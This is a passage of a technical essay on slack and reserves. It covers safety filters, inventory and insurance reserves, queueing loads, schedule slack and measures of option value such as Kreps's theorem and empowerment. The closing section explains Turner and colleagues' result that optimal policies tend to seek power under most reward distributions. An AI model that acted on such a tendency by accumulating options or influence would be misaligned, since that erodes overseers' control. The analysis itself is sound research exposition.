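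This assumes nobody minds when the robot turns back early. If the owner has promised eight deliveries, the robot falls short by about 0.15 deliveries per outing on average. The rule still beats the fixed plan unless each broken promise is as bad as losing about four deliveries.

### Staying inside the safe set

The kernel shows where an agent is safe, but a controller also needs a rule for what it may do at each moment. A *control barrier function*, h(x), gives every state a number that is zero or more in the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may take any action that satisfies

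dh/dt ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. When h is large, it may fall quickly. As h gets closer to zero it has to fall more slowly, and at zero it can't fall at all. If α(h) = kh, then h can never drop below h(0)e^(−kt), so it stays positive.

Suppose a warehouse robot can set its speed instantly, h is its distance from a wall in metres, and k is 0.5 per second. The robot may approach the wall at up to 5 metres a second from ten metres away, but only at up to 0.5 metres a second from one metre away. The controller commonly works out the action it would take without the wall, then makes the smallest change that satisfies the inequality. Far from the wall, usually no change is needed, so the constraint doesn't bind.

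The hard part is finding a function h for which the controller always has a permitted action. If the robot needs time to brake, h can't just be the distance to the wall. At speed v, with a maximum braking rate b, the robot needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, so a suitable h is the distance minus v²/(2b). At 4 metres per second, with a braking rate of 2 metres per second squared, it needs 4 metres. If the wall is 3 metres away, h is −1 and the robot will hit it.

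In *model predictive control*, the controller plans several steps ahead with a model, carries out the first step, measures the result and plans again. The best plan under the model often runs up against a limit, where even a tiny disturbance could push the system past it. *Constraint tightening* prevents this by giving the planner stricter limits than the real ones. The gap between the two sets of limits has to cover all the disturbance that could build up over the plan.

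Suppose gusts can push a drone in a corridor up to 10 centimetres sideways each second. Without corrections, it could be a metre off course after ten seconds, so its planned path has to stay a metre from the walls. If it corrects half of any existing deviation each second, the worst case is 10 + 5 + 2.5 + …, which never exceeds 20 centimetres. The delivery robot's threshold includes a similar margin: 10 units for a normal delivery, 10 for the trip home, and 5 of tightening in case the delivery uses more than normal.

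### Many dimensions and learned models

Computing the delivery robot's kernel took one line of arithmetic because only the robot's charge mattered. The usual method for harder problems divides each variable's range into a grid and checks every combination. With 100 values per variable, two variables give 10,000 combinations and six give a trillion.

A coarser grid takes less computation but can lead to unsafe states being classified as safe. *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems* (2025) reports that existing algorithms for viability kernels may make this error at any finite resolution. It proposes a method that overestimates the backward reachable set however coarse the grid is, so any error is on the side of caution. The method also gives each state a value instead of a yes or no.

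Neural networks can avoid the grid. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) builds on DeepReach, which trains a network to satisfy the equation for clearance at randomly sampled states. DeepReach calculates clearance by multiplying the network's output by the time remaining and adding the state's current distance from failure. At the final moment no time remains, so the answer is exact, and training works backwards from there. DeepReach can handle more variables than a grid can, but the paper describes it as inefficient with data, particularly for systems with many variables and complicated dynamics.

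Errors matter most at the boundary, where a small error can make a state look safe when failure is already unavoidable. An agent that relies on a learned boundary probably also needs to tighten it by requiring a clearance well above zero.

### Robustness in one place and fragility in another

The owner is only guaranteed never to lose the robot if no delivery uses more than 15 units. The robot starts its last delivery with exactly 25 units on about 39% of outings, and if that delivery used 20, the robot could not get home. Raising the threshold to 30 would protect the robot in that case, but would lower the average to 7.46 deliveries even if no delivery ever used 20. If a delivery could use any amount, the robot could never safely leave the depot.

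Someone therefore has to decide which disturbances to include, and this requires some of the judgement about likelihood that the margin seemed to avoid. Info-gap decision theory is a method for finding how wrong a model can be before the result becomes unacceptable. It doesn't fix the size of the set of disturbances in advance, but it still needs a way to measure that size.

Sometimes a gain in robustness has to come with a loss elsewhere. The engineer Hendrik Bode showed that this holds for feedback. Let S(ω) = 1/(1 + L(ω)), the factor by which feedback scales a disturbance of frequency ω. If the open loop is stable and its response falls off fast enough at high frequencies, then

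∫ ln|S(ω)| dω = 0, taken over all frequencies from zero to infinity.

A controller that reduces disturbances at some frequencies must therefore amplify them at others. Suppose it cuts disturbances tenfold over a band one unit wide, which contributes ln 0.1, or −2.3, to the integral. It can spread the compensating +2.3 over a band ten units wide and amplify disturbances there by about 26%. If it has only two units, it must amplify them by a factor of about 3.2. If the open loop is unstable, the integral is positive, so the controller must amplify disturbances even more for the same reduction.

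This law doesn't apply to the linear-quadratic regulator, because the response of its idealised loop falls off too slowly at high frequencies. The regulator satisfies |1 + L| ≥ 1, so it doesn't amplify a disturbance at any frequency. Real motors and sensors add lags that the idealised equations leave out, so a regulator built from them won't have the full guarantee.

Carlson and Doyle's *Highly Optimized Tolerance* later found a similar tradeoff in a model without feedback. Trees are planted on a 32-by-32 grid, and a spark burns the tree it hits and every tree connected to it. The yield is the average share of the grid that still has trees after one spark. If trees are planted at random, the yield peaks at a moderate density and collapses at higher densities, because most of the trees are then connected. Carlson and Doyle instead add trees one at a time, each where it most increases the expected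 yield given where sparks are likely to land. This produces a dense forest divided by firebreaks, with a yield above 0.9.

This forest copes very well with the sparks it was designed for. But one extra tree in a firebreak lets a fire through to the next block. The firebreaks are also concentrated where sparks are likely, leaving large unbroken blocks elsewhere. If sparks start landing evenly across the grid, large fires become more common than small ones. A random forest is far less sensitive to either change, though its yield is much lower.

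Carlson and Doyle also claim that optimisation of this kind explains why the sizes of many disasters follow a power law, in which very large events are rare but much more common than under a bell curve. *Re-inventing Willis* objects that a general version of their model gets its power law only by assuming other power laws. This objection doesn't affect the fragility, which depends only on where the firebreaks are. Carlson and Doyle note that engineers commonly deal with the fragility by settling for less than the peak yield. They accept a thinner forest, and some of the unplanted land protects against flaws they didn't foresee.

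## Deciding how large a reserve to hold

Holding a margin means giving up other uses of the resource. The 10 units of battery that protect the robot on a bad outing could have powered another delivery when nothing went wrong. If an agent knows roughly how likely disturbances are, it can treat its slack as a *reserve*, a stock of a resource held back from planned use, and calculate how large that reserve should be.

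### When one more unit is worth keeping

Suppose the baker also sells to passers-by, and has to bake their loaves before she knows how many will come. An unsold loaf costs her £1 in ingredients, and a missed sale costs her £3 in profit. If p is the chance that someone buys the next loaf she bakes, baking it gains her £3 × p on average and loses her £1 × (1 − p). The gain is larger than the loss if p is above a quarter. So she should keep adding loaves until she has enough on three days out of four.

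Economists call this the *newsvendor rule*, after a seller who must buy the day's papers before he knows how many he can sell. If a unit short costs C and a unit left over costs H, the best stock is the one that meets demand with probability

C / (C + H).

This fraction is the *critical ratio*. If the number of passers-by follows a bell curve with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 6, the baker, whose ratio is 0.75, should bake about 24 loaves. If the two costs were swapped, the ratio would be 0.25 and she should bake only 16, even though she would run out on most days.

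If demand follows a bell curve, the best reserve grows slowly as shortages become worse relative to surpluses. When a shortage is 9 times as bad as a surplus, the best stock is 1.3 standard deviations above mean demand. At 99 times it is 2.3, and at 999 times it is 3.1. But if very large demands are more common than a bell curve predicts, the reserve has to grow much faster. For example, if the chance that demand exceeds x is proportional to 1/x², making a shortage a hundred times worse multiplies the best stock by about ten. Unfortunately, agents usually have the least data about the largest demands.

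The robot's problem is slightly different, because running out by one unit costs its owner as much as running out by ten. But she can still compare each plan with the next, as we did to find that seven deliveries beat eight if losing the robot costs more than about 26. The same calculation for the other fixed plans gives:

| Cost of losing the robot, in deliveries | Best fixed plan | Reserve above normal use |
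|---|---|---|
| Below 1.7 | 9 deliveries | 0 units |
| 1.7 to 26 | 8 deliveries | 10 units |
| 26 to about 5,700 | 7 deliveries | 20 units |
| Above about 5,700 | 6 deliveries | 30 units |

The owner therefore doesn't need a precise value for the robot. Any figure from 2 to 26 leads to the same plan.

### A reserve that has to last

Unlike the robot, which recharges after every outing, an insurer draws on the same reserve year after year. In the Cramér–Lundberg model, premiums come in steadily, claims arrive at random moments, and the insurer is ruined if its reserve ever falls below zero. Suppose one claim arrives per unit of time on average, and claim sizes follow an exponential distribution with a mean of 1. If a claim exceeds a given amount, the excess is then also exponential with a mean of 1. The insurer charges 10% more than it expects to pay out, a *loading* of 10%, so its premium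 income is 1.1 per unit of time.

To find the probability of ruin, let U be the current reserve and choose a positive number R that keeps the average of e^(−RU) constant. In a short time dt, premiums reduce e^(−RU) by a fraction 1.1R dt. With probability dt a claim arrives, which multiplies it by 1/(1 − R) on average. These effects cancel if

1.1R = 1/(1 − R) − 1, which gives R = 0.1/1.1, or about 0.091.

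An insurer with an initial reserve of u starts with e^(−Ru). If it survives, its reserve grows without limit and e^(−RU) falls to zero. If it fails, the last claim overshoots the reserve by an exponential amount, so e^(−RU) averages 1/(1 − R), which is 1.1. Since the overall average never changes,

e^(−Ru) = 1.1 × probability of ruin.

The probability of ruin is therefore about 0.91 with no reserve, 0.094 with a reserve of 25 average claims, and 0.010 with a reserve of 50. Each additional 25 average claims in reserve divides the probability by almost ten.

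A higher income can replace part of the reserve. With a loading of 20%, a reserve of 25 gives a ruin probability of 0.013, so doubling the loading reduces the probability of ruin nearly as much as doubling the reserve. With no loading, ruin is certain eventually, and a larger initial reserve can only delay it. The same is true of someone whose income only matches their average spending and who never cuts back.

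The exponential formula holds only if large claims are very rare. If claim sizes follow a power law, no positive R satisfies the equation, and the probability of ruin falls much more slowly as the reserve grows.

### Saving against risk

Unlike this insurer, a household can spend less when its reserve runs low. How much it should save depends on how risk changes the value of an extra pound. Let u(c) be the utility of spending c. An extra pound next month is then worth u′(c). If next month's spending will differ from c by a random amount with mean zero and variance σ², the expected value of an extra pound is roughly

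u′(c) + ½σ²u‴(c).

If the third derivative, u‴, is positive, risk makes next month's money more valuable and the household saves more. The economist Miles Kimball defined *prudence* as −u‴/u″. A household facing this risk saves as if next month's spending would be lower by half the variance times its prudence.

Suppose utility is the logarithm of spending, and a household will have £1,500 or £2,500 next month with equal probability. Its prudence at the average of £2,000 is 2/2,000, so it saves as if it expected £125 less than the average. If it has £2,000 now and earns no interest, it saves about £61. If it were certain to have £2,000 next month, it would save nothing.

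Prudence differs from risk aversion, which is the willingness to pay to remove a risk. A household with quadratic utility dislikes risk but saves nothing extra because of it, since u‴ is zero. The household with logarithmic utility would pay about £64 to receive the average for certain, but it saves as if the average were £125 lower. *Precautionary Saving and Consumption Smoothing Across Time and Possibilities* shows that prudence is always stronger than risk aversion for people who mind a given gamble less as they get richer.

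Impatience makes a household want a smaller reserve. An impatient household saves when it has little wealth, because a bad month would hurt it severely, and spends its wealth down when it has a lot. Its wealth therefore tends to return to a target between these extremes, a pattern economists call *buffer-stock saving*.

Some households should hold no reserve. *Optimal Savings under Transition Uncertainty and Learning Dynamics* (2026) proves that, in its model, a household that can't borrow spends everything if and only if its wealth is below a threshold that depends on the state of the economy and the household's beliefs. A lack of savings is therefore weak evidence of carelessness, because the household may need the money more now than it probably will later.

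More threats don't always call for a larger reserve. The economists Carroll and Kimball show that a limit on borrowing strengthens the motive to save when wealth is near the level where the limit starts to bind. But a second limit or risk can weaken the motive by hiding the effect of the first. For example, a household that can't borrow this year may have more money next year, and so less to fear from next year's risks.

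### Spare capacity and waiting

Some reserves are rates rather than stocks. A repair desk that can handle ten jobs a day and receives eight has spare capacity, but it can't save Monday's idle hours for Friday. Too little spare capacity makes jobs wait.

*Utilisation*, or load, is the share of time that the desk is busy, written ρ. In the simplest queue, one server handles customers who arrive at random and independently, and service times are exponential. Let T be the average time a customer spends in the system, including service, measured in average service times. By Little's result, a general law of queues, the average number of customers in the system is ρT. A new arrival finds that many people ahead of her on average, waits one service time for each, and then needs one for herself. So

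T = ρT + 1, which gives T = 1/(1 − ρ).

| Load | Time in the system, in service times | Throughput divided by time |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 0.250 |
| 60% | 2.5 | 0.240 |
| 80% | 5 | 0.160 |
| 90% | 10 | 0.090 |
| 95% | 20 | 0.048 |

If a job takes an hour, raising the load from 80% to 90% adds five hours to the average customer's total time in the system, and raising it from 90% to 95% adds another ten.

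All of this delay comes from randomness. If customers arrived at perfectly regular intervals and each took exactly the same time, the desk could be busy all day without a queue. *Kingman's formula* shows roughly how much the randomness matters:

average wait before service ≈ ρ/(1 − ρ) × (a² + s²)/2 service times,

where a is the standard deviation of the times between arrivals divided by their mean, and s is the same ratio for service times. Both are 1 in the simplest queue, so at 90% load the wait is nine service times. If an appointment system and standard procedures halved both ratios, the wait would be only 2.25. To get the wait that low without reducing variability, the desk would have to cut its load to 69%. Making work more predictable can therefore replace a good deal of spare capacity.

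### Whether 60% is the best load

In the comments on Mowshowitz's essay, a reader claimed that any system whose parts pass information to each other reaches its highest throughput at about 60% of its maximum load. Another reader reported living at about 60% for a year, with generally good results. A third noted that the average speed in the marathon world record is 55% of the average speed in the 100-metre record.

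The simplest queue doesn't give this result. At any load below 100%, everyone who arrives eventually gets served, so throughput equals the arrival rate and keeps rising until full load. Real networks can lose throughput when overloaded. *Congestion Avoidance in Computer Networks with a Connectionless Network Layer* (Jain, Ramakrishnan and Chiu, 1988) describes throughput that keeps up with the load, levels off at the network's capacity, and may then drop suddenly as queues overflow and the network discards data. But this drop happens once the load exceeds capacity, well above 60%.

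A figure close to 60% does appear if the aim is to maximise throughput divided by delay, which network engineers call *power*. In the simplest queue, power is ρ(1 − ρ), which peaks at 50% load. Kleinrock (2018), in *Internet Congestion Control Using the Power Metric*, gives a formula for random arrivals with any distribution of service times:

best load = 1 / (1 + √((1 + s²)/2)).

If every service takes the same time, s is zero and the best load is about 59%. The reader's figure may have come from this case, although the comment gave no derivation. The best load falls as service times become more variable, reaching a third when s is about 2.6. Kleinrock also shows that in all these cases, the system contains exactly one customer on average at its best load.

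Power is only one way of trading throughput against delay, though Tsai and Kleinrock (2025) still use it as the goal for networks with many routes. Jain and colleagues let a designer give throughput more weight by raising it to an exponent α before dividing by delay. In the simplest queue, the best load is then α/(1 + α). An exponent of 1.5 gives a load of 60%, and an exponent of 4 gives 80%, a figure that another of Mowshowitz's readers had found in several places. The choice between these loads depends on how much the designer minds delay.

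If the designer can put a price on waiting, she can calculate the best load directly. Suppose λ customers arrive per hour, each unit of hourly capacity costs k per hour, and each customer's time costs h per hour. If m is the spare capacity, there are λ/m customers in the system on average, so the part of the cost she can change is km + hλ/m. This is lowest when

m = √(hλ/k).

Even for the simplest queue, the best percentage load depends on how many customers arrive. If h and k are equal, a desk that receives one customer an hour needs capacity for two, a load of 50%. With 100 customers an hour it needs capacity for 110, a load of 91%, and with 10,000 it needs capacity for 10,100, a load of 99%.

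Speed matters for the same reason. *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models* (2013) gives the example of a network router at 95.2% load, with about 20 packets in the system on average. Each packet spends about 21 service times there, which is only ten millionths of a second.

### Where to put spare time in a schedule

Once an agent has decided how large a reserve to hold, it has to decide where to hold it. Suppose a painter has until 5 p.m. to finish a wall. She plans to start two hours of priming at 8 a.m. and four hours of painting at 11 a.m. The priming has one hour of *free slack*, because it can start up to an hour late without delaying the painting. It has three hours of *total slack*, because it can start up to three hours late without making her miss the deadline.

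The gap before eleven is useful if an assistant is coming at eleven to do the painting. But if only the deadline matters and painting never starts early, she should close the gap and leave all three spare hours at the end, where either job can use them. Otherwise, the hour set aside for priming is lost if the priming finishes on time.

Loman, Pascual and colleagues, in *Robust Parallel Machine Scheduling*, tested how well 19 measures predict a schedule's robustness. They took 24 scheduling problems with 30 to 100 jobs on 4 to 12 machines, built 970 schedules for each, and simulated every schedule 1,000 times with random job lengths. Three measures best predicted whether the work would finish by the deadline: the sum of the jobs' total slack, the smallest total slack of any job, and an estimate of the probability of finishing on time. The best predictors of whether jobs would start on time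 either compared free slack with the delay each job was likely to cause or estimated the starting delays directly. The plain sum of free slack predicted both outcomes poorly, perhaps because it counts a long gap in full even when the job before it is unlikely to overrun.

Loman and colleagues then had a search program build schedules that scored well on the best of these measures. The sum of total slack now did very badly, producing schedules that gave little protection against missing the deadline. The estimated probability of finishing on time worked much better as a goal. The sum probably did badly because it counts the same spare hour once for every job that could use it. The painter has only three spare hours, but the total slacks of her two jobs, three and two, add up to five. A program can therefore raise the sum without helping the job most likely to cause a late finish.

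### Sharing a reserve

Suppose four independent tasks each have a standard deviation of one hour, and the planner wants a reserve of two standard deviations. If each task has its own reserve, she needs eight hours in all. But the variances of independent tasks add, so the total time has a variance of 4 and a standard deviation of two hours. A shared reserve of four hours therefore covers two standard deviations of the total. In general, n similar independent tasks need a shared reserve √n times the reserve for one task, instead of n times.

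The saving shrinks if the tasks tend to go wrong together. With a correlation of 0.5 between each pair, the shared reserve has to be 6.3 hours, and with perfect correlation, pooling saves nothing.

The robot already benefits from pooling. If it set aside 5 units for each of its eight deliveries, it would need a reserve of 40. Its shared reserve of 10 is enough on 96% of outings, because few outings include more than two deliveries that need the extra 5 units.

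Pooling normally requires a resource that every task can use, like battery charge. Whitacre and Bender (2009), in *Networked buffering*, argue that partial overlap in what resources can do can be enough. For example, suppose that in a small shop Ann can bake or deliver, Bill can deliver or serve, and Carol can serve or do the accounts. If the shop needs another baker and the accounts aren't urgent, Carol's spare time can help even though she can't bake. She can take over serving from Bill, Bill can take over deliveries from Ann, and Ann can bake.

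Whitacre and Bender tested the idea in a simple model of genes and proteins, in which each protein can do two jobs. In one version, proteins came in groups with identical abilities. In the other, each protein shared only one of its jobs with any one neighbour, but both versions had the same total abilities. The version with partial overlap tolerated more combinations of broken genes. This advantage disappeared when they let only the proteins that shared a job with the broken gene's protein respond. About half the robustness of the overlapping version came from longer chains of substitutions.

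Whitacre and Bender conclude that robustness need not come at the expense of efficiency, contrary to what Carlson and Doyle's work on forests and firebreaks suggests. This conclusion seems too broad, because their proteins need no extra resources to gain a second function and can switch to it whenever the system needs it. People have to learn a second job and keep in practice, which takes time from the first. They also note that identical parts are easier to manage and often cheaper in a predictable environment.

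### Recovery near zero spare capacity

*SkillChain-Gym* (Sanoja, 2026) simulates a factory where training workers to be more flexible takes time away from production. Four workers, each with eight hours per shift, make two products. A worker can work on a product only if their skill at it is above 0.6 on a scale from 0 to 1. Each hour of training raises a skill by 0.05, so a worker starting from zero needs at least 12 hours. Skills also fade by 0.5% per shift.

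In the hardest test, a new product arrives without warning at a random point in a 60-shift run and needs a skill no worker has. Meeting all demand then takes about 30 hours of production per shift. Sanoja varied the limit on production hours and ran each setting 50 times, using a policy that trains workers only when it predicts a shortage. A run counts as recovered if the backlog of unfilled orders returns to its earlier level.

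| Hours per shift above demand | Share of runs that recovered | Average shifts to recover, if they did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6% | 32.3 |
| 1 | 76% | 15.1 |
| 2 | 98% | 8.9 |
| 8 | 96% | 9.2 |

A backlog builds up while the workers train, and only hours beyond current demand can reduce it. With one spare hour per shift, clearing 15 hours of backlog takes 15 shifts. With none, the factory has to wait for a chance run of low demand. Increasing the spare hours from two to eight probably brought no improvement because the four workers can supply only 32 hours in total, so a limit of 38 is no more useful than a limit of 32. In a second set of runs, demand was 24 hours, so the workers could use all eight spare hours. Average recovery time then fell from 5.9 shifts with two spare hours to 2.7 with eight.

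Training workers in advance is another kind of reserve. Sanoja compared the reactive policy with fixed plans that train workers in the first five shifts. When the new product came as a surprise, plans with 40 or 60 hours of training cost less than the reactive policy in 49 of 50 runs. A 120-hour plan cost more in every run because it took too much time from production, while a 30-hour plan didn't bring any worker up to the threshold for the new skill. When the product was known in advance, the reactive policy beat the 80-hour plan in all 50 runs and did at least as well as the plans with the least training.

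The factory is invented, and Sanoja doesn't claim that its rates of learning and forgetting match real workers'. The fixed plans also had an unfair advantage, because their design already reflected which skills might become critical. A real manager would have to guess, and a factory with dozens of possible new products couldn't train for all of them.

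## Measuring the options an agent keeps open

An agent's *option set* contains the outcomes or actions still available to it in its current state. A factory that trains workers for a product it may never make gains an option without adding to its stock of anything. Economists, philosophers and roboticists have all tried to measure the size or worth of this set, and each attempt is a candidate definition of slack. If slack is defined this way, spare battery charge and spare money matter only for what they let the agent do.

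### Counting options

The simplest measure is the number of options. Pattanaik and Xu (1990), in *On Ranking Opportunity Sets in Terms of Freedom of Choice*, prove that three mild-looking axioms leave no alternative to it. They rank *menus*, which are sets of options from which the agent will pick one:

1. Any two menus with a single option offer equal freedom.
2. A menu of two options offers more freedom than either option alone.
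3. Adding the same new option to two menus, or removing a shared option from both, doesn't change how they rank against each other.

The proof starts with the menus {a} and {c}, which tie by the first axiom. Adding b to both shows that {a, b} and {b, c} tie. Likewise, {b} and {d} tie, and adding c to both shows that {b, c} and {c, d} tie. So {a, b} ties with {c, d}, even though they share no options. Repeating these steps shows that larger menus of equal size also tie. The second and third axioms then place every menu above any menu with fewer options. Pattanaik and Xu themselves describe counting as naive.

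Foster (2010), in *Freedom, Opportunity and Wellbeing*, weakens the second and third axioms to find out which axiom is responsible for the result. The weaker second axiom requires only that two options are never worse than one, and the weaker third covers only adding options. The rankings that remain all count options up to some limit and ignore any beyond it, so Foster attributes the result to the first axiom. Cote (2021), in *Measuring Freedom, and its Value*, considers that axiom beyond dispute, because two people who have no choice at all must be equally unfree.

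For slack, the third axiom looks more doubtful. Suppose one commuter can get to work only by a red bus and another only by train, and then a blue bus that both can take starts running on the red bus's route. According to the axiom, the two commuters still tie. But a traffic jam would delay both of the first commuter's buses, while the second can take the bus when the trains fail and the train when the roads are blocked. Near-duplicates therefore seem to be a counterexample to the part of the axiom about adding options, which Foster regards as uncontroversial.

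Counting also fails one of the baker's tests, because a ban on selling fireworks lowers the count even though she would never have sold them. Cote describes several ways to fix this. Pattanaik and Xu later proposed that a new option adds freedom only if some rational person could prefer it to everything already available. Ian Carter weights each action by the region of space and time it affects and counts overlapping regions once, so near-duplicates add little. But on his measure, someone whose clap would start an avalanche gains more freedom from clapping than someone whose clap only makes a noise. That difference has little to do with how well either could cope with a bad month. Rewarding variety directly is also difficult, since Martin van Hees proved that several plausible rules for doing so can't produce a consistent ranking.

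### Kreps's theorem

Another approach values a menu by its best item alone. Fireworks then add no value to the baker's menu, but neither does any other option she wouldn't choose. As with the robot's spare battery, this leaves out uncertainty, here about what the agent will want.

Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, made this idea exact. Suppose the agent picks a menu now and an item from it later, when it will have one of several possible tastes. Let U(x, s) be how good item x is under taste s. The value of menu A is

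V(A) = Σₛ max U(x, s), with the maximum taken over the items x in A.

In words, find the best item in the menu under each taste, then add up the results.

Foster gives the example of Kamala, a film fan who wants dancing on some nights and fights on others. Suppose four films score 4, 3, 2 and 1 on a dancing night, and 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a fighting night. If a set of films is worth the sum of its best scores on the two nights, any film alone is worth 5. The two extreme films together are worth 4 + 4 = 8, and the two middle films 3 + 3 = 6. All four together are still worth 8, because Kamala would never choose a middle film if she had both extremes.

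Kreps proved that an agent's ranking of menus fits this formula, for some finite list of tastes, if and only if it meets three conditions:

- The agent can rank any two menus, and its rankings are consistent with one another.
- A menu is never worse than a smaller menu it contains.
- If adding some items to a menu brings no benefit, adding them still brings none after the menu has grown in other ways.

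So an agent that values options in this orderly way behaves exactly as if it were unsure what it will want, even if it never thinks about its future tastes or has no doubt about them. The "tastes" can also stand for circumstances, since an umbrella is more useful on a wet day than a dry one. For the baker, fireworks add no value because they are never the best thing to sell, but the hill road does because it is the best route when the river floods.

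The theorem has two limitations as a basis for measuring slack. It only ranks menus, so the fact that 8 is a third more than 6 means nothing unless the scores come from somewhere else, such as known probabilities and payoffs. The list of tastes also isn't unique. Suppose an agent ranks menus drawn from three items purely by size. Three tastes, each of which values a different item at 1 and the others at 0, give menus of one, two and three items the values 1, 2 and 3. Six tastes, one for each possible order of the items, with scores of 2, 1 and 0, give the values 6, 10 and 12. Both lists produce the same ranking, so nobody could tell from the agent's choice of menu which is correct. The three-taste list also shows that counting items is a special case of Kreps's formula, for an agent that is equally likely to want any one item and has no use for the others.

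Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini's *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (2001) removes most of this ambiguity by letting menus contain lotteries over items, which reveal more about the agent's tastes. It also drops the condition that extra options never hurt. A smoker who is trying to quit may prefer a house without cigarettes, so a measure that rises with every added option would overstate her slack.

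### What it is worth to wait

An agent's first choice often determines its later options. In 1984, the economists Robert Jones and Joseph Ostroy compared positions by what an agent can reach from them at a given cost. A tenant might move to another city for £1,000, while a homeowner would pay £15,000 in fees. One position is more flexible than another if, for any given budget, the agent can reach everything from it that it could reach from the other. Jones and Ostroy showed that, under certain conditions, an agent that expects to learn more before its second choice should start from a more flexible position.

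Some first choices can't be undone, such as flooding a valley to build a dam. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, and independently Claude Henry, showed that a decision-maker who ignores that it will learn more later will make such choices too readily. Suppose a project will turn out to be worth either 10 or −8, with equal probability. The agent can start now, or give up 1 to wait until it knows which.

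| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 | 1 |
| Wait and learn | ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 − 1 | 4 |
| Wait without learning | ½ × 10 − ½ × 8 − 1 | 0 |

An agent that doesn't account for what it will learn values starting now at 1 and waiting at 0, so it starts at once. Learning raises the value of waiting from 0 to 4, and this increase of 4 is the *quasi-option value*. The net advantage of waiting over starting now is smaller, 4 − 1 = 3.

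Kreps's formula gives the same numbers if each circumstance is weighted by its probability. A menu with both "build" and "don't build" is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5, and a menu with only "build" is worth 1. The agent should therefore accept a loss of at most 4, from delay or anything else, to keep both options.

The size of the possible gain has no effect on this decision. If the good result were 20 instead of 10, acting now would be worth 6 and waiting 9, still a difference of 3. Waiting helps only by avoiding the loss of 8, which happens half the time.

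The value of waiting depends on how reliable the news is. If the news is right only 80% of the time, waiting is worth 2.2. If it is right 60% of the time, waiting is worth 0.4, and the agent should act now. Waiting and acting now are equally good when the news is right two-thirds of the time. For the same reason, the delivery robot needs a working battery gauge to benefit from being able to turn back. With a broken gauge it could still go home after any delivery, but it could do no better than the best fixed plan.

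### Empowerment

All these values depend on a list of tastes or payoffs. In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure called *empowerment* that needs neither. They treated the agent's surroundings as a communication channel, with actions going in and later states coming out. The *mutual information* I(A; S) between an action A and a later state S is the average number of bits that someone who sees the state learns about the action. It depends on how often the agent takes each action, and empowerment is its highest possible value:

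empowerment = max I(A; S), with the maximum taken over all probability distributions for A.

Engineers call this quantity the capacity of the channel. A can be a single action or a whole sequence.

In a deterministic world, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach. Eight states give 3 bits, and an agent whose actions make no difference has zero. A robot that can stay put or step north, south, east or west can reach 13 squares of an open floor within two steps, so its empowerment is 3.7 bits. In a corridor it can reach only five squares, and its empowerment falls to 2.3 bits.

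Empowerment is also lower when options are unreliable. A two-way switch that always works gives its user one bit of empowerment. If it does the opposite of what the user intends one time in ten, it gives 0.53 bits.

*Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) explains why the formula takes a maximum instead of assuming that the agent chooses its actions at random. Suppose an agent has 100 actions, and 99 of them have the same effect. If the agent picks at random, the mutual information is less than a tenth of a bit. But the agent has two distinct choices, and the maximum is one bit, reached by using the odd action half the time. Actions with exactly the same result therefore add nothing, but actions whose results differ only slightly still count as separate options if the agent can distinguish those results.

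Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv took S to be what the agent's own sensors register. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the subject, therefore describes the measure as combining how much an agent can influence the world with how much of that influence it can perceive, two properties that control engineers treat separately.

### POWER

Turner and colleagues wanted to know whether agents with very different goals would all tend to keep their options open. Their measure, which they call POWER, brings goals back but doesn't commit to any one of them. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, begin with a *reward function* R, which gives each state a number for how good it is to be there. The *value function* V*(s) is the best expected total reward obtainable from state s, where the agent multiplies rewards by a factor γ, between 0 and 1, for each step of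 delay. POWER is an average over reward functions:

POWER(s) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the present state, which the agent can no longer affect. The factor in front turns the total into an average reward per step.

Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. A dead end, where the agent must stay for ever, has a POWER of 1/2, the average of one such number. If the agent can go to either of two places and stay there, its POWER is 2/3, the average of the higher of two such numbers. With n such places, its POWER is n/(n + 1), so each further option adds less than the one before. This calculation closely resembles Kreps's, which uses tastes instead of reward functions. Both find the best option under each taste or reward function, then combine the results.

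### A hall and a yard

Suppose a robot has to go through one of two doors and can't come back. One door leads to a hall with eight storerooms and the other to a yard with two loading bays. Once through a door, the robot can enter any one of the rooms or bays on that side, where it then has to stay. It can tell all ten destinations apart.

The hall's POWER depends on how the storerooms' rewards are related. If the eight rooms are interchangeable, every reward function gives them all the same reward, but if they hold different goods, their rewards may be independent.

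| Starting point | Empowerment | POWER, interchangeable storerooms | POWER, independent storerooms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall | 3 bits | 1/2 | 8/9 |
| Yard | 1 bit | 2/3 | 2/3 |

When the storerooms are interchangeable, the two measures rank the doors differently, and POWER's ranking is more sensible. Empowerment rates the hall higher because it counts eight choices that make no difference. Multi-agent researchers sometimes avoid this problem by deciding which features of the state count. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" that selects only the features the agent wants to control. But choosing the sensor requires some knowledge of the agent's goals, which empowerment was supposed to do without.

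POWER has the opposite weakness, because its answer can change completely with the distribution of reward functions. As Turner and colleagues point out, a distribution that rewards only a dead end gives that dead end the highest POWER of any state. They respond by comparing states across many distributions at once. In the case of the hall and the yard, suppose that two of the ten destinations have rewards of their own and the other eight share one. There are 45 ways to choose the two:

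- In 28 of them, both are storerooms. The hall then offers three different rewards and the yard one, so the hall wins by 3/4 to 1/2.
- In 16, one is a storeroom and the other a bay, and the two starting points tie at 2/3.
- In only one are both of them bays, and there the yard wins.

Turner and colleagues prove more generally that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much POWER under most distributions. This helps predict what agents with unknown goals will tend to do, but it is less useful for measuring the slack of one particular agent. If the robot's owner knows that her storerooms are interchangeable, she is in the one case out of 45 where the yard is better, so the other 44 are irrelevant to her.

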